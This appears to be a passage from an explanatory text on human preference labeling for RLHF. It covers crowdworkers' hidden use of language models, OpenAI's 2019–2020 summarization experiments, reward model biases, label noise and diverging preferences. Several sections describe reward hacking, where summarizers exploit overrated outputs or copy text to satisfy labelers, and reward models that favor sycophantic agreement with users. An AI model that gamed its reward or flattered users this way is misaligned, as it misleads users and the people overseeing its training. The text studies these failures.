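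A month later, the same team tested countermeasures on Prolific, where 720 workers summarized similar abstracts (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023). With no precautions, an estimated 28% used a language model. That fell to 16% when the researchers asked workers directly not to use one and also either blocked copying and pasting or showed the abstract as an image. Among summaries that appeared to be human, though, those from workers who had been asked not to use a model kept fewer of the abstract's essential keywords. When asked afterwards, only 11 of the 31 workers whom the strictest checks had caught admitted using a model.

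For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed workers on Prolific and Mechanical Turk about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. All participants had approval rates above 98%. Xu and Malkin suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using AI, because these participants pasted outside text into their answers in telltale patterns or admitted using a model. Some of the admissions may have been careless clicks, so the 84% may reflect unreliable work as well as AI use.

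Familiar controls had mixed results in this study. A minimum time would not have helped, because the suspected AI users took longer than other people (a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six). A multiple-choice comprehension question worked better, with 67% of the suspected users answering correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Leading models could all answer it, so those who got it wrong had probably used AI only for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 28% of participants still used a model, while 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

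Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, so figures for other platforms are now more relevant to new studies. The best estimate for Prolific comes from Sehgal and colleagues, who observed ChatGPT use directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. Workers had used ChatGPT for 1.0% of the submissions, with no clear rise over time. Although 68% of these workers had used it at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted work. The true rate could be higher, because most participants also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have. It could also be lower among Prolific workers as a whole, because weekly users may rely on ChatGPT more than the average worker does.

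This is compatible with the much higher rates for summarizing medical abstracts, which is laborious for people and easy for a model. Rating summaries probably falls in between, since answering takes one click but reading the source can take several minutes. A researcher would also have trouble noticing an AI-generated rating. About half of the assisted submissions in the Prolific study involved choices, ratings or exact answers, but the platform's optional detector for AI-written answers covers only open-ended questions. Approval rates won't identify workers who use AI either, because researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 in which the instructions had clearly prohibited AI. Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking signs of AI use for each worker across many studies, since a small group does most of it.

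Different checks are needed to detect programs that complete whole studies without a person. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a video-based attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents. This check does little to catch a person who watches the video and then asks a chatbot for the ratings.

Screening for agreement could even favor workers who use a language model to rate summaries. If several of them give the same summaries to the same model, their ratings will tend to match, even where the model is wrong, and the Dawid-Skene method may count the matches as evidence of accuracy. The ratings might still be good, since GPT-4 matched the experts much better than any group of crowdworkers did in the study by Zhang and colleagues. But a researcher who wanted to know what people think of a summary would be paying several workers for one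 model's ratings.

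## OpenAI's summarization experiments of 2019 and 2020

A model that learns from people's judgments can also learn their mistakes and shortcuts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from OpenAI, where a summarizer trained on labelers' choices learned to copy sentences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes OpenAI's second attempt, in which researchers used larger models and collected labels much more carefully.

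### From labelers' choices to a reward

Both projects trained the summarizer in three steps:

1. Labelers compare summaries of the same source and choose the best one.
2. Researchers train a reward model to predict these choices. It is a language model with a modified last layer, so that it takes a source and a summary and outputs a single number, the reward.
3. The summarizer writes new summaries and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, then makes the summarizer more likely to write summaries that score well.

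In 2020, labelers chose between two summaries, and the reward model followed the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two scores gives the odds of each choice. For one comparison, training tries to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −ln σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>chosen</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>rejected</sub>))

Here *x* is the source, *r* is the reward for a summary *y*, and σ is the logistic function. Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to Summary A of the Harwick bridge item, which has "weeks" instead of "months", and 0.4 to the accurate but sparse Summary B. It then predicts that a labeler will choose A with a probability of σ(0.8), or 69%. The loss is 0.37 if the labeler chooses A and 1.17 if the labeler chooses B, so training makes a larger correction when the choice is B. In 2019, labelers chose the best of four summaries, so the reward model predicted each one's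 chance of being chosen as e<sup>*r*</sup> divided by the sum of e<sup>*r*</sup> for all four.

The loss depends only on which summary the labeler chose. When labelers choose A, its reward rises by the same amount whether they missed the error or noticed it and decided that the extra details mattered more.

For the third step, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* ln(*π*<sub>tuned</sub>(*y* | *x*) / *π*<sub>start</sub>(*y* | *x*))

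The two *π* terms are the probabilities that the tuned summarizer and its starting version would write this summary. With *β* at 0.05, the value used for the main models, a summary that the tuned version is 100 times as likely to write as the starting version incurs a penalty of 0.05 × ln 100, or 0.23. The change is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than that, which corresponds to labelers preferring the new summary at least 56% of the time.

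The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on labels for only a narrow range of summaries. Its predictions for very different texts can be badly wrong, and reinforcement learning tends to find the texts that the reward model overrates. When Ziegler and colleagues left out the penalty in a test on continuing stories, the language model produced strings of words such as "easily easily easily".

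Stiennon and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty. As they weakened it, labelers at first liked the summaries better, then liked them less and less, even though the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising. OpenAI published one of these later summaries, based on a post by a 28-year-old man who wondered if he was too old for gymnastics. It begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

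### A summarizer that learned to copy

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarize news articles from CNN/DailyMail and posts from Reddit. For Reddit, the reference summaries were those that users often add to the end of their own long posts, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". The company Scale AI supplied the labelers. Its instructions for Reddit posts, reproduced in the paper, described a good summary as useful, accurate about the important points and understandable on its own. They described a bad one as including information that was not in the text, but did not mention copying.

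The main models each used 60,000 labels, collected while training ran. Labelers judged the latest version's summaries, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times along the way. This was the result:

| | Reddit posts | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that the tuned model copied whole from the source | 71% | 98% |
| Labelers preferred the tuned model to the original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
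| Labelers preferred the tuned model to the references | 96% | 84% |
| Labelers preferred the tuned model to lead-3 | 45% | 40% |
| Labelers preferred lead-3 to the references | 97% | 89% |

Training greatly improved the model's summaries by the labelers' standard, although the labelers preferred the first three sentences of the source even more. The model was selective about what it copied. It copied from the very beginning of 28% of Reddit posts, but of only 0.2% of posts that opened with filler such as "hi" or "okay". However, the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so this selectivity doesn't show that the reward model had learned anything beyond a preference for copying.

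Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 sometimes copied before any tuning, and those summaries were accurate. Labelers chose them, as their instructions required, and training made copying more common. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the tuned model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 6 in each dataset for the original GPT-2.

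They also tuned a version that had first learned to imitate the reference summaries. It copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit and 30% on news, but its paraphrases often swapped names or merged unrelated statements, and only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate. Labelers preferred the copying model to this one 80% of the time on Reddit and 74% on news, and the accuracy counts support their preference.

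The second explanation is that labelers used copying as a shortcut. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes their rule as "if the summary copies, then select it", which lets a labeler finish quickly without judging what the summary says. Unlike accuracy, this shortcut would explain why labelers also preferred copied sentences to the references, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

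The evidence for the shortcut is indirect because it comes from the labelers' choices, not from observing how they worked. Length may also explain those choices. The model's summaries had to be 55 to 75 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, while a reference could be much shorter. One user wrote a long post about a musician and summarized it as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The tuned model copied four sentences from the post, and a conscientious labeler could easily have preferred them.

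### Why quality control missed it

The training run had to wait for new labels, so Scale typically returned them within about half an hour. To check the freelancers' work at that speed, Scale used a large number of questions that a few trusted labelers had answered in advance. It mixed the questions on which several trusted labelers agreed into the freelancers' tasks, and removed freelancers who got too many of those questions wrong.

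These test questions used summaries from the original GPT-2. As training went on, the model's summaries looked less and less like these, so freelancers could tell which questions were tests. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had ended. The test questions would also have missed the copying shortcut if the trusted labelers also used it.

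Bad labeling was harder to recognize because the task was difficult. Often all four summaries had some fault, and a labeler who chose differently from the researchers might have cared more about a different fault. Ziegler and colleagues had first asked for scores from 1 to 10, but labelers adjusted their standards as the model changed, and people could get past the checks by giving mostly 7s and 8s.

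After the experiment, the researchers measured agreement on 100 Reddit questions that five labelers had answered. Two researchers answered the same questions. These are the chances that two people chose the same summary out of four:

| | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% |
| A labeler and a researcher | 38% (±5) |
| Two labelers | 46% (±2) |
| Two researchers | 61% (±5) |

The paper's main text gives 46% as the rate of agreement between labelers and researchers, but the appendix gives that figure for two labelers, so somebody probably copied it from the wrong row. The table shows that the researchers shared a standard that labelers mostly did not follow. Labelers also agreed with one another more than with the researchers, as they would if they shared a shortcut, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure. All the summaries in this check came from the original GPT-2, so the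 figures do not show how people judged the later summaries, which were mostly copied.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the quality of the labels had held the project back. They planned to collect labels in batches, which would leave time to check them before training. They also suggested asking labelers to describe a problem with each summary or to correct it, since two people who disagree about a summary's worst fault may still agree that both faults are real.

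### Training the labelers

Stiennon and colleagues switched to collecting human comparisons of summaries in batches in 2020. After labelers judged a large batch, the researchers trained a reward model on all the labels collected so far and used it to tune the summarizer. Later batches included the tuned model's summaries, along with reference summaries and summaries from earlier models. The researchers did not follow a fixed schedule.

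For the training data, labelers compared only summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers removed posts that a general reader would struggle to understand, and kept only reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens so that length would matter less. They used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 774 million for the GPT-2 model, and trained them on the reference summaries before involving any labelers. Because several things changed at once, the project cannot show how much of the improvement came from better labels.

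The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and wrote instructions for a larger group. According to OpenAI, about 80 contractors took part and were paid by the hour. This removed one reason to take shortcuts, since labelers earned no more by working faster.

New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers did not keep labelers who were too slow or agreed with them too little.

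For the real comparisons, labelers read each summary before reading the post and wrote down what they thought it meant. A labeler who started with Summary A might write that the Harwick bridge would reopen in mid-April. They would then easily notice the error when they read in the source that the closure would last six months. A labeler who read the source first might fill in the right length from memory and miss the wrong word. After reading the post, labelers recorded their choice on a nine-point scale, from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other.

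The researchers kept checking the labels after training. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers find disagreements between labelers and show them some of these cases to help them improve. Now and then the researchers answered questions themselves. For each labeler, they estimated the level of stated confidence needed for the labeler to agree with the researchers 80% of the time. Labelers could ask questions in a chat room, during office hours or sometimes in video calls. The researchers kept good labelers for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

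To detect drift in labelers' standards, OpenAI included in most batches comparisons between the references and summaries from the same model, which had been trained only on the references. Because the model stayed the same, a change in how often labelers preferred its summaries would have meant that their standards had changed. That rate stayed roughly constant. The check would not have revealed a bias present from the start, such as a preference for longer summaries.

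### How well labelers and researchers agreed

Stiennon and colleagues report several agreement rates, all for choices between two summaries, where guessing would produce 50%:

| Summaries compared | Two labelers | Labeler and researcher | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 1.3-billion model trained on references | 69% | 77% | 73% |
| From the 6.7-billion model trained on references | 71% | – | – |
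| From the 6.7-billion model tuned on labels | 60% | – | – |
| All training comparisons | 72% | 73% | – |

The paper presents the first row's 77% as its main result. But apart from sampling error, two groups judging the same comparisons cannot agree with each other more often than members of the more consistent group agree among themselves. If 80% of labelers and 80% of researchers prefer the same summary, a labeler and a researcher will match 68% of the time, as often as two labelers will. If the groups lean differently, they will agree with each other less often than the more consistent group agrees internally. The 77% probably came from easier comparisons or better labelers than the 69% did, so the 73% for all the training comparisons is a safer estimate.

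Labelers agreed with researchers much more in 2020 than in 2019. The raw percentages are not comparable, because chance agreement is 25% with four summaries, as in 2019, and 50% with two, as in 2020, but the correction for chance used in Cohen's kappa makes them roughly comparable. After this correction, agreement between researchers was about the same in both years, at (61 − 25)/75, or 0.48, in 2019 and (73 − 50)/50, or 0.46, in 2020. Agreement between labelers and researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.46, which matched the agreement between researchers.

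Labelers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time (±6 percentage points) when comparing summaries from the tuned model. This may reflect the difficulty of the comparisons rather than less careful work. The researchers themselves agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, such as a model's summary against a reference, and 65% on the hardest, between two summaries from the same tuned model. When the researchers discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time, so many of the disagreements were over points that one person had missed or could be persuaded of.

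Labelers seem to have known that these comparisons were hard. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 177,467 comparisons from the project and found that when both summaries came from the same model, labelers were less confident than the estimated difference in quality would predict. The paper also tested the reward model's assumption that a given difference in quality produces the same odds for every kind of pair. Choices between two summaries from one model appeared 1.17 times as decisive as choices between a human's summary and a model's, but only 1.02 and 1.08 times as decisive in separate analyses of two parts of the data. Bakshi and colleagues consider the test inconclusive.

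The researchers collected only one label for most comparisons so that they could cover more summaries. For comparisons with several labels, the majority choice of three labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one labeler. If each labeler independently had a 72% chance of agreeing with the researchers, the majority would agree with them 81% of the time (0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28). Voting may have helped less than this because labelers tended to make the same mistakes.

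But this comparison is rough, because it treats the researcher's answer as the truth. If every comparison has a right answer and everyone makes errors independently, two researchers who agree 73% of the time must each be right about 84% of the time. A labeler who agrees with them 72% of the time must then be right about 82% of the time. The majority vote of three such labelers would be right 92% of the time, but it would agree with a researcher only 78% of the time, since the researcher is sometimes wrong, and this is very close to the measured 77%.

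The match could be a coincidence, because the 73% and the 72% come from different sets of comparisons. Comparisons vary in difficulty. If labelers agreed with researchers 94% of the time on half the comparisons and 50% of the time on the rest, the average would still be 72%, but a majority of three would reach only 74%. The small gain from voting is therefore not enough to tell whether labelers shared mistakes.

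### What the labelers preferred

These labelers preferred summaries from the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to the references 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the references, 43% of the time. The tuned 6.7-billion-parameter model reached about 70%.

Length explains part of this result. OpenAI reports that labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and that the models came to write the longest ones allowed, 48 tokens. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted each choice from which models had written the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. They then calculated how often labelers would prefer each model's summary if both summaries were equally long. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 70% to 65%. Length also explained about a third of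 its lead over the model of the same size trained only on reference summaries.

The correction may go too far, because it also removes the benefit of useful extra details. In labelers' separate ratings on the seven-point rubric, coverage improved the most. They gave the tuned 6.7-billion-parameter model a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the references and 20% for the model trained to imitate them.

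However, the reward model was more biased toward longer summaries than people were. Labelers made small edits to improve some summaries. Other people preferred the edited version 84% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher 83% of the time. When the edit had made the summary shorter, people still preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

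About two thirds of the posts in the dataset were about relationships, and many of them asked for advice. The smaller reward model had also learned to favor summaries that did so, even when the post didn't. The researchers took reference summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody was asking for advice, and added the question "What should I do?" The smaller model preferred the version with the question about two thirds of the time, and the larger one did so about a quarter of the time.

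The copying had mostly disappeared. Measured by shared word pairs, 46% of the tuned 6.7-billion-parameter model's text overlapped with the post, compared with 49% for the version trained only on reference summaries. Ziegler and colleagues used a different measure, but a model that copied 71% of its sentences whole could not have scored as low as 46%.

### A second look at lead-3

Labelers in 2020 still preferred lead-3 to the references on CNN/DailyMail, giving lead-3 an average overall quality score of 6.23 out of 7 and the references 5.54. Stiennon and colleagues investigated this preference because it had seemed to be evidence of a shortcut in 2019.

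Length was again part of the reason, since lead-3 was about 50% longer than the references. The researchers estimated that it would have scored 5.68 at the references' length, which is still slightly higher than the references scored. Among 143 pairs of scores, labelers rated lead-3 at least three points higher in 20 cases and the reference at least three points higher in 7. In the 20 cases favoring lead-3, the reference omitted a key point of the article 13 times and included information that was not in the article 10 times. The references were highlights from news sites, written for people who could see the headline, but the dataset left the headlines out. The researchers read the labelers' explanations and concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable.

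This makes the 2019 results on news harder to interpret. Some of the 2019 labelers may have preferred copied sentences because the references were incomplete or seemed to contain made-up information, as they did to the more careful labelers of 2020. The 2019 researchers judged the references more favorably, but they did not report a similar check of individual cases.

The evidence for a shortcut is stronger on Reddit. In 2019, labelers preferred the first three sentences of a post to the user's own summary 97% of the time, but in 2020, labelers gave copied openings poor scores. In one post, a woman who had forgotten to give her boss her schedule from a second job asked how to make up for it. The first two sentences mention her age, her boss's age and the two jobs, but not the problem. A labeler scored them 3 out of 7 overall and the reference 6. The labelers account for only part of the change,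 because the researchers had also filtered out very short references.

### Leaving out the weaker labels

Stiennon and colleagues also tried leaving weaker labels out of the training data, but this generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that labelers gave with low confidence were less useful than the others, but including them still improved the reward model. Leaving out labels from the labelers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

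One likely reason is that filtering leaves less data. Even a labeler who is right 65% of the time provides some information about which summaries people prefer. Doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, removing a quarter of the labels would lower accuracy by about half a point, and the better quality of the remaining labels would have to make up for that loss.

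The finding also applies only to labelers who had passed the training and kept their jobs. It does not show that screening is unnecessary, because the people who would have harmed the data most had already left. The 2019 labels would better test whether screening is necessary, since the researchers had not trained those labelers in this way.

Low-confidence comparisons may also teach a reward model something that easy ones do not. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took comparisons from this project that more than one labeler had judged and trained reward models on four sets of 2,000: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mixture covering the whole range, and a random sample. The mixture produced the most accurate model and the low-agreement set clearly the least accurate, so disagreement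 was not useful in itself. Gooding and Mansoor argue that labelers agree most easily when one summary is obviously bad, and that a reward model learns little from such cases about choosing between two decent summaries.

The choice of comparisons also affected which qualities the reward models detected. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with the experts' ratings in SummEval:

| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
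|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Whole range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

These are rank correlations. The mixture that best predicted labelers' choices was much worse than the high-agreement set at detecting factual inconsistency. Each result comes from one small training set, so chance may explain some of the differences. But a developer who judges a filter only by the reward model's overall accuracy could miss this kind of weakness.

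### Whose standard the labelers learned

These experiments treated agreement with the researchers as a sign of quality. Stiennon and colleagues openly defined the task as producing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired labelers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. They chose, trained and dismissed labelers partly based on how well they agreed with the researchers. High agreement therefore shows that the labelers had learned the researchers' standard, but not that the people who read summaries share it. A labeler with a consistent and sensible preference for shorter summaries could have failed the training.

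The standard included debatable choices. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. One difficult comparison concerned a post by a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother and about arranging her bridal party. The first summary mentioned both worries but wrongly said she was unsure whether to try on dresses. The second contained no errors but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. The choice resembles the one between Summaries A and B of the Harwick item, and researchers who ranked accuracy first might have trained labelers to decide it differently.

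Somebody still has to set a standard, and the 2019 project shows what can happen if labelers do not know what it is. Stiennon and colleagues thought that deciding what makes a good summary was fairly straightforward. But they wrote that researchers' labels should probably not be the "gold standard" for tasks on which people disagree about the right behavior. For those tasks, they recommended that developers include people from affected groups in defining good behavior and hire them as labelers.

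Among the 21 project labelers who answered a voluntary survey, 62% were women, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino and none were 60 or older. Whatever their backgrounds, labelers had to agree with the researchers often enough to keep the job. Hiring a more representative group would therefore change the standard only if its members could also influence the instructions and the answers used in training.

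The final results depend on the same standard, because the researchers had trained the labelers who preferred the tuned models to the references. Ziegler and colleagues had already warned that such a test shows only that a model satisfies its labelers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the method to many other tasks. To address this concern, OpenAI also hired labelers for that paper who had produced none of the training data and had taken no screening test. They agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened labelers, but this figure does not show whether they shared the researchers' standard.

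Later experiments with the Reddit summaries have often used models as judges. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the 2020 training procedure and used GPT-3.5 to compare the resulting summaries with the reference summaries. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) used both GPT-4 and a reward model. With Llama 2 as the summarizer, the reward model scored one standard training method six percentage points above another, while GPT-4 rated the two about equally, with the second slightly ahead. Neither study surveyed Reddit users about which summaries they would rather read.

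## How labeling errors and disagreement affect a reward model

Suppose that 74% of labelers prefer Summary A of the Harwick bridge item, which is detailed but gives the wrong length for the closure, to the accurate but sparse Summary B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's score will settle ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05, above B's. At least three quite different situations could produce these votes:

| Situation | Share of votes for A | Correct score difference (A minus B) |
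|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes: 90% of careful judges prefer A, but a fifth of all labels come out reversed | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 | 2.20 |
| A shared mistake: 35% of careful judges prefer A, but 60% of labelers never open the source and always choose A because it sounds well informed | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.74 | −0.62 |
| Different tastes: four-fifths of labelers choose A 90% of the time, and the rest choose it 10% of the time | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 | 2.20 for most people, −2.20 for the others |

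If each labeler judges the pair once, no analysis of the votes can show whether a choice came from a slip of the mouse, a mistaken habit, or a preference. Asking the same labelers again would help, because they would usually not repeat a slip but would repeat a habit or a preference. Pointing out the error would then separate habits from preferences, at least among labelers who are willing to change their answers.

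### Random mistakes

If a share *p* of careful judges prefer A, and each label has a probability *ε* of coming out reversed, the share of votes for A is

*q* = *p*(1 − *ε*) + (1 − *p*)*ε* = 0.5 + (1 − 2*ε*)(*p* − 0.5)

With *p* at 0.9 and *ε* at 0.2, A's lead over an even split shrinks from 40 percentage points to 24, and the learned score difference falls from 2.20 to 1.05. But A stays ahead at any error rate below 50%, and more labels make up for the noise. A majority of five careful judges would choose A 99% of the time. With a fifth of the labels reversed, a majority of five would favor A only 89% of the time, but increasing the number of votes to 21 would bring that back to 99%.

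A developer who knows the error rate can also correct for it, since *p* = (*q* − *ε*)/(1 − 2*ε*), which here is (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6, or 0.9. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model:

corrected loss = ((1 − *ε*) × loss for the recorded choice − *ε* × loss for the opposite choice) / (1 − 2*ε*)

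At an error rate of 50%, the denominator is zero and nothing can be learned from the votes. The guide puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%. However, the correction does harm if something other than random error explains the votes. If the labelers share a mistake, it doubles A's lead when B should be ahead. If they have different tastes, it treats much of the minority's preference as error.

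Experiments confirm that a reward model can still rank responses fairly well when many of its training labels are random. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replaced varying shares of the training labels with random ones, then scored the model on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers where guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.804 with a quarter of the labels replaced, 0.757 with half replaced and 0.532 with all replaced.

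Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, also measured the size of the score differences. Wu reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in a public collection of 160,800 comparisons of chatbot answers and trained two kinds of reward model on them. At 10%, accuracy on unaltered test comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score difference shrank faster, halving at an error rate of about 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

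Smaller differences between rewards are not a serious problem in themselves. In OpenAI's 2020 training formula, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty *β*, so a developer could compensate by halving *β*. But Wu also found problems that changing *β* would not fix. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed, perhaps because noise hides subtle qualities before obvious ones. The reward models also got worse at picking the best of up to 64 answers as the error rate rose, as judged by a model trained on the original labels.

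It also matters which labels are wrong. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in three ways, then counted how often the smaller reward model disagreed with the version trained on the original labels. The two disagreed on 20% of test pairs when the errors were random, 23% when they were all on the clearest comparisons, and 40% when they were all on the closest ones. People are more likely to make mistakes on close comparisons, so a single error rate may describe real labels poorly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes estimating a separate rate for each pair. Wu's test was harsher than real labeling, though, because it reversed every label in the targeted group, while people who find a comparison difficult still get some of them right.

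### Mistakes that labelers share

Collecting more labels does not correct a mistake that labelers share. With 100 votes, the 95% confidence interval for Summary A's share runs from about 65% to 83%. With 10,000 votes, it runs from about 73% to 75%. The developer can then be almost certain that most labelers choose A, even though most careful judges would choose B.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether confident wording could cause such a mistake. They had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious or assertive in some cases. Crowdworkers from Prolific marked the errors in the outputs, and were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. These are the shares of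 outputs in which each group found errors, leaving out those in which the model refused the task:

| Instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Misstates the request, crowdworkers | Misstates the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

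For summaries, the request included the article, so the last two columns cover disagreement with the source. Crowdworkers found factual errors in assertive outputs less than a third as often as in cautious ones, while the researchers found them twice as often. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs of each kind, so their exact figures are uncertain, but sampling error is unlikely to explain such opposite results.

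Inattention is not a good explanation either. In a related experiment, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different request, and the workers rated it lower than the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. Combining several workers' answers can hide errors that most people miss. If each worker has a 30% chance of noticing an error, a majority of three will notice it only 22% of the time.

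Ratings of overall quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68, so a reward model trained on the quality ratings might learn to favor confident wording. Hosking and colleagues point out that the correlation doesn't show which causes which. Models told to be cautious did get the lowest quality ratings, but they also tended to write shorter outputs and refused the task more often.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied a related bias, a preference for answers that agree with a user's false belief. They proved that a reward model learns this bias from labelers even with unlimited labels. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels, agreeing answers get higher rewards on average exactly when the labelers' log-odds of preferring them are positive on average.

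Because the average is over log-odds, a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. If labelers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine comparisons and 2% of the time in a tenth, the average is (9 × 0.41 − 3.89)/10, or about −0.02. The reward model therefore scores correcting the user slightly higher, even though most labelers chose the agreeing answer in nine of the ten comparisons.

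Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of candidates made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the others. The experiment does not show that labelers caused the bias toward agreement, because a reward model that cannot identify the correct answer could also score the agreeing answers higher.

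### Readers who want different things

Suppose that half of all readers want detail and choose Summary A 90% of the time, while the other half want brevity and choose B 90% of the time. Each summary wins half the comparisons, so the score difference is ln(0.5/0.5), or 0. The reward model scores the two equally, as it would if readers had chosen at random, even though every reader has a strong preference. A small change in the mix of labelers can then decide which summary scores higher. If 60% of labelers want detail, A wins 58% of the comparisons, and reinforcement learning pushes the summarizer toward detail for everyone.

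*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of chatbot answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair. People preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs with only slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these pairs to identify likely causes. The most common was the amount of detail, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the answers were a possible cause in 14% and 24%, respectively.

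These causes are the researchers' own interpretations. If one answer is longer and also contains an error, either difference could have divided the labelers, and asking them might not reveal which one did. Wu had 50 people each make 20 choices between chatbot answers and explain some of them. In four cases per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected. This shows that a plausible explanation may have little to do with the choice, though it doesn't show that the choices were wrong, because the swaps came afterward.

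Zhang and colleagues found that reward models often give different scores to two answers that divide people evenly, though in theory the scores should be similar. They trained one on HelpSteer2, using a single combined rating for each answer. On a five-point scale, its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when labelers agreed on the better answer, and by 1.34 points when some labelers strongly preferred each answer. When most labelers called the pair a tie, the difference was 0.86. The model could evidently detect some pairs of similar quality, but not pairs that divided people.

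The calculation with two equal groups assumes that the reward model was trained on people's votes for every pair it scores. In practice, the model has to generalize from other pairs. If most labelers usually prefer longer answers, it may score the longer answer much higher even when people disagree about which answer is better.

### Training on the distribution of votes

Developers often combine several votes into one label by taking the majority's choice, which discards the evidence of disagreement. If the training data records only that A won, the loss on that pair keeps falling as A's lead grows. With the actual vote share, the loss is

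−(0.74 ln σ(*d*) + 0.26 ln(1 − σ(*d*)))

where *d* is the score difference and σ is the logistic function. This loss is lowest when *d* is 1.05, so a larger lead costs the model something. The shares are only rough estimates when few people vote, however. With a true share of 74%, four labelers would unanimously choose A 30% of the time.

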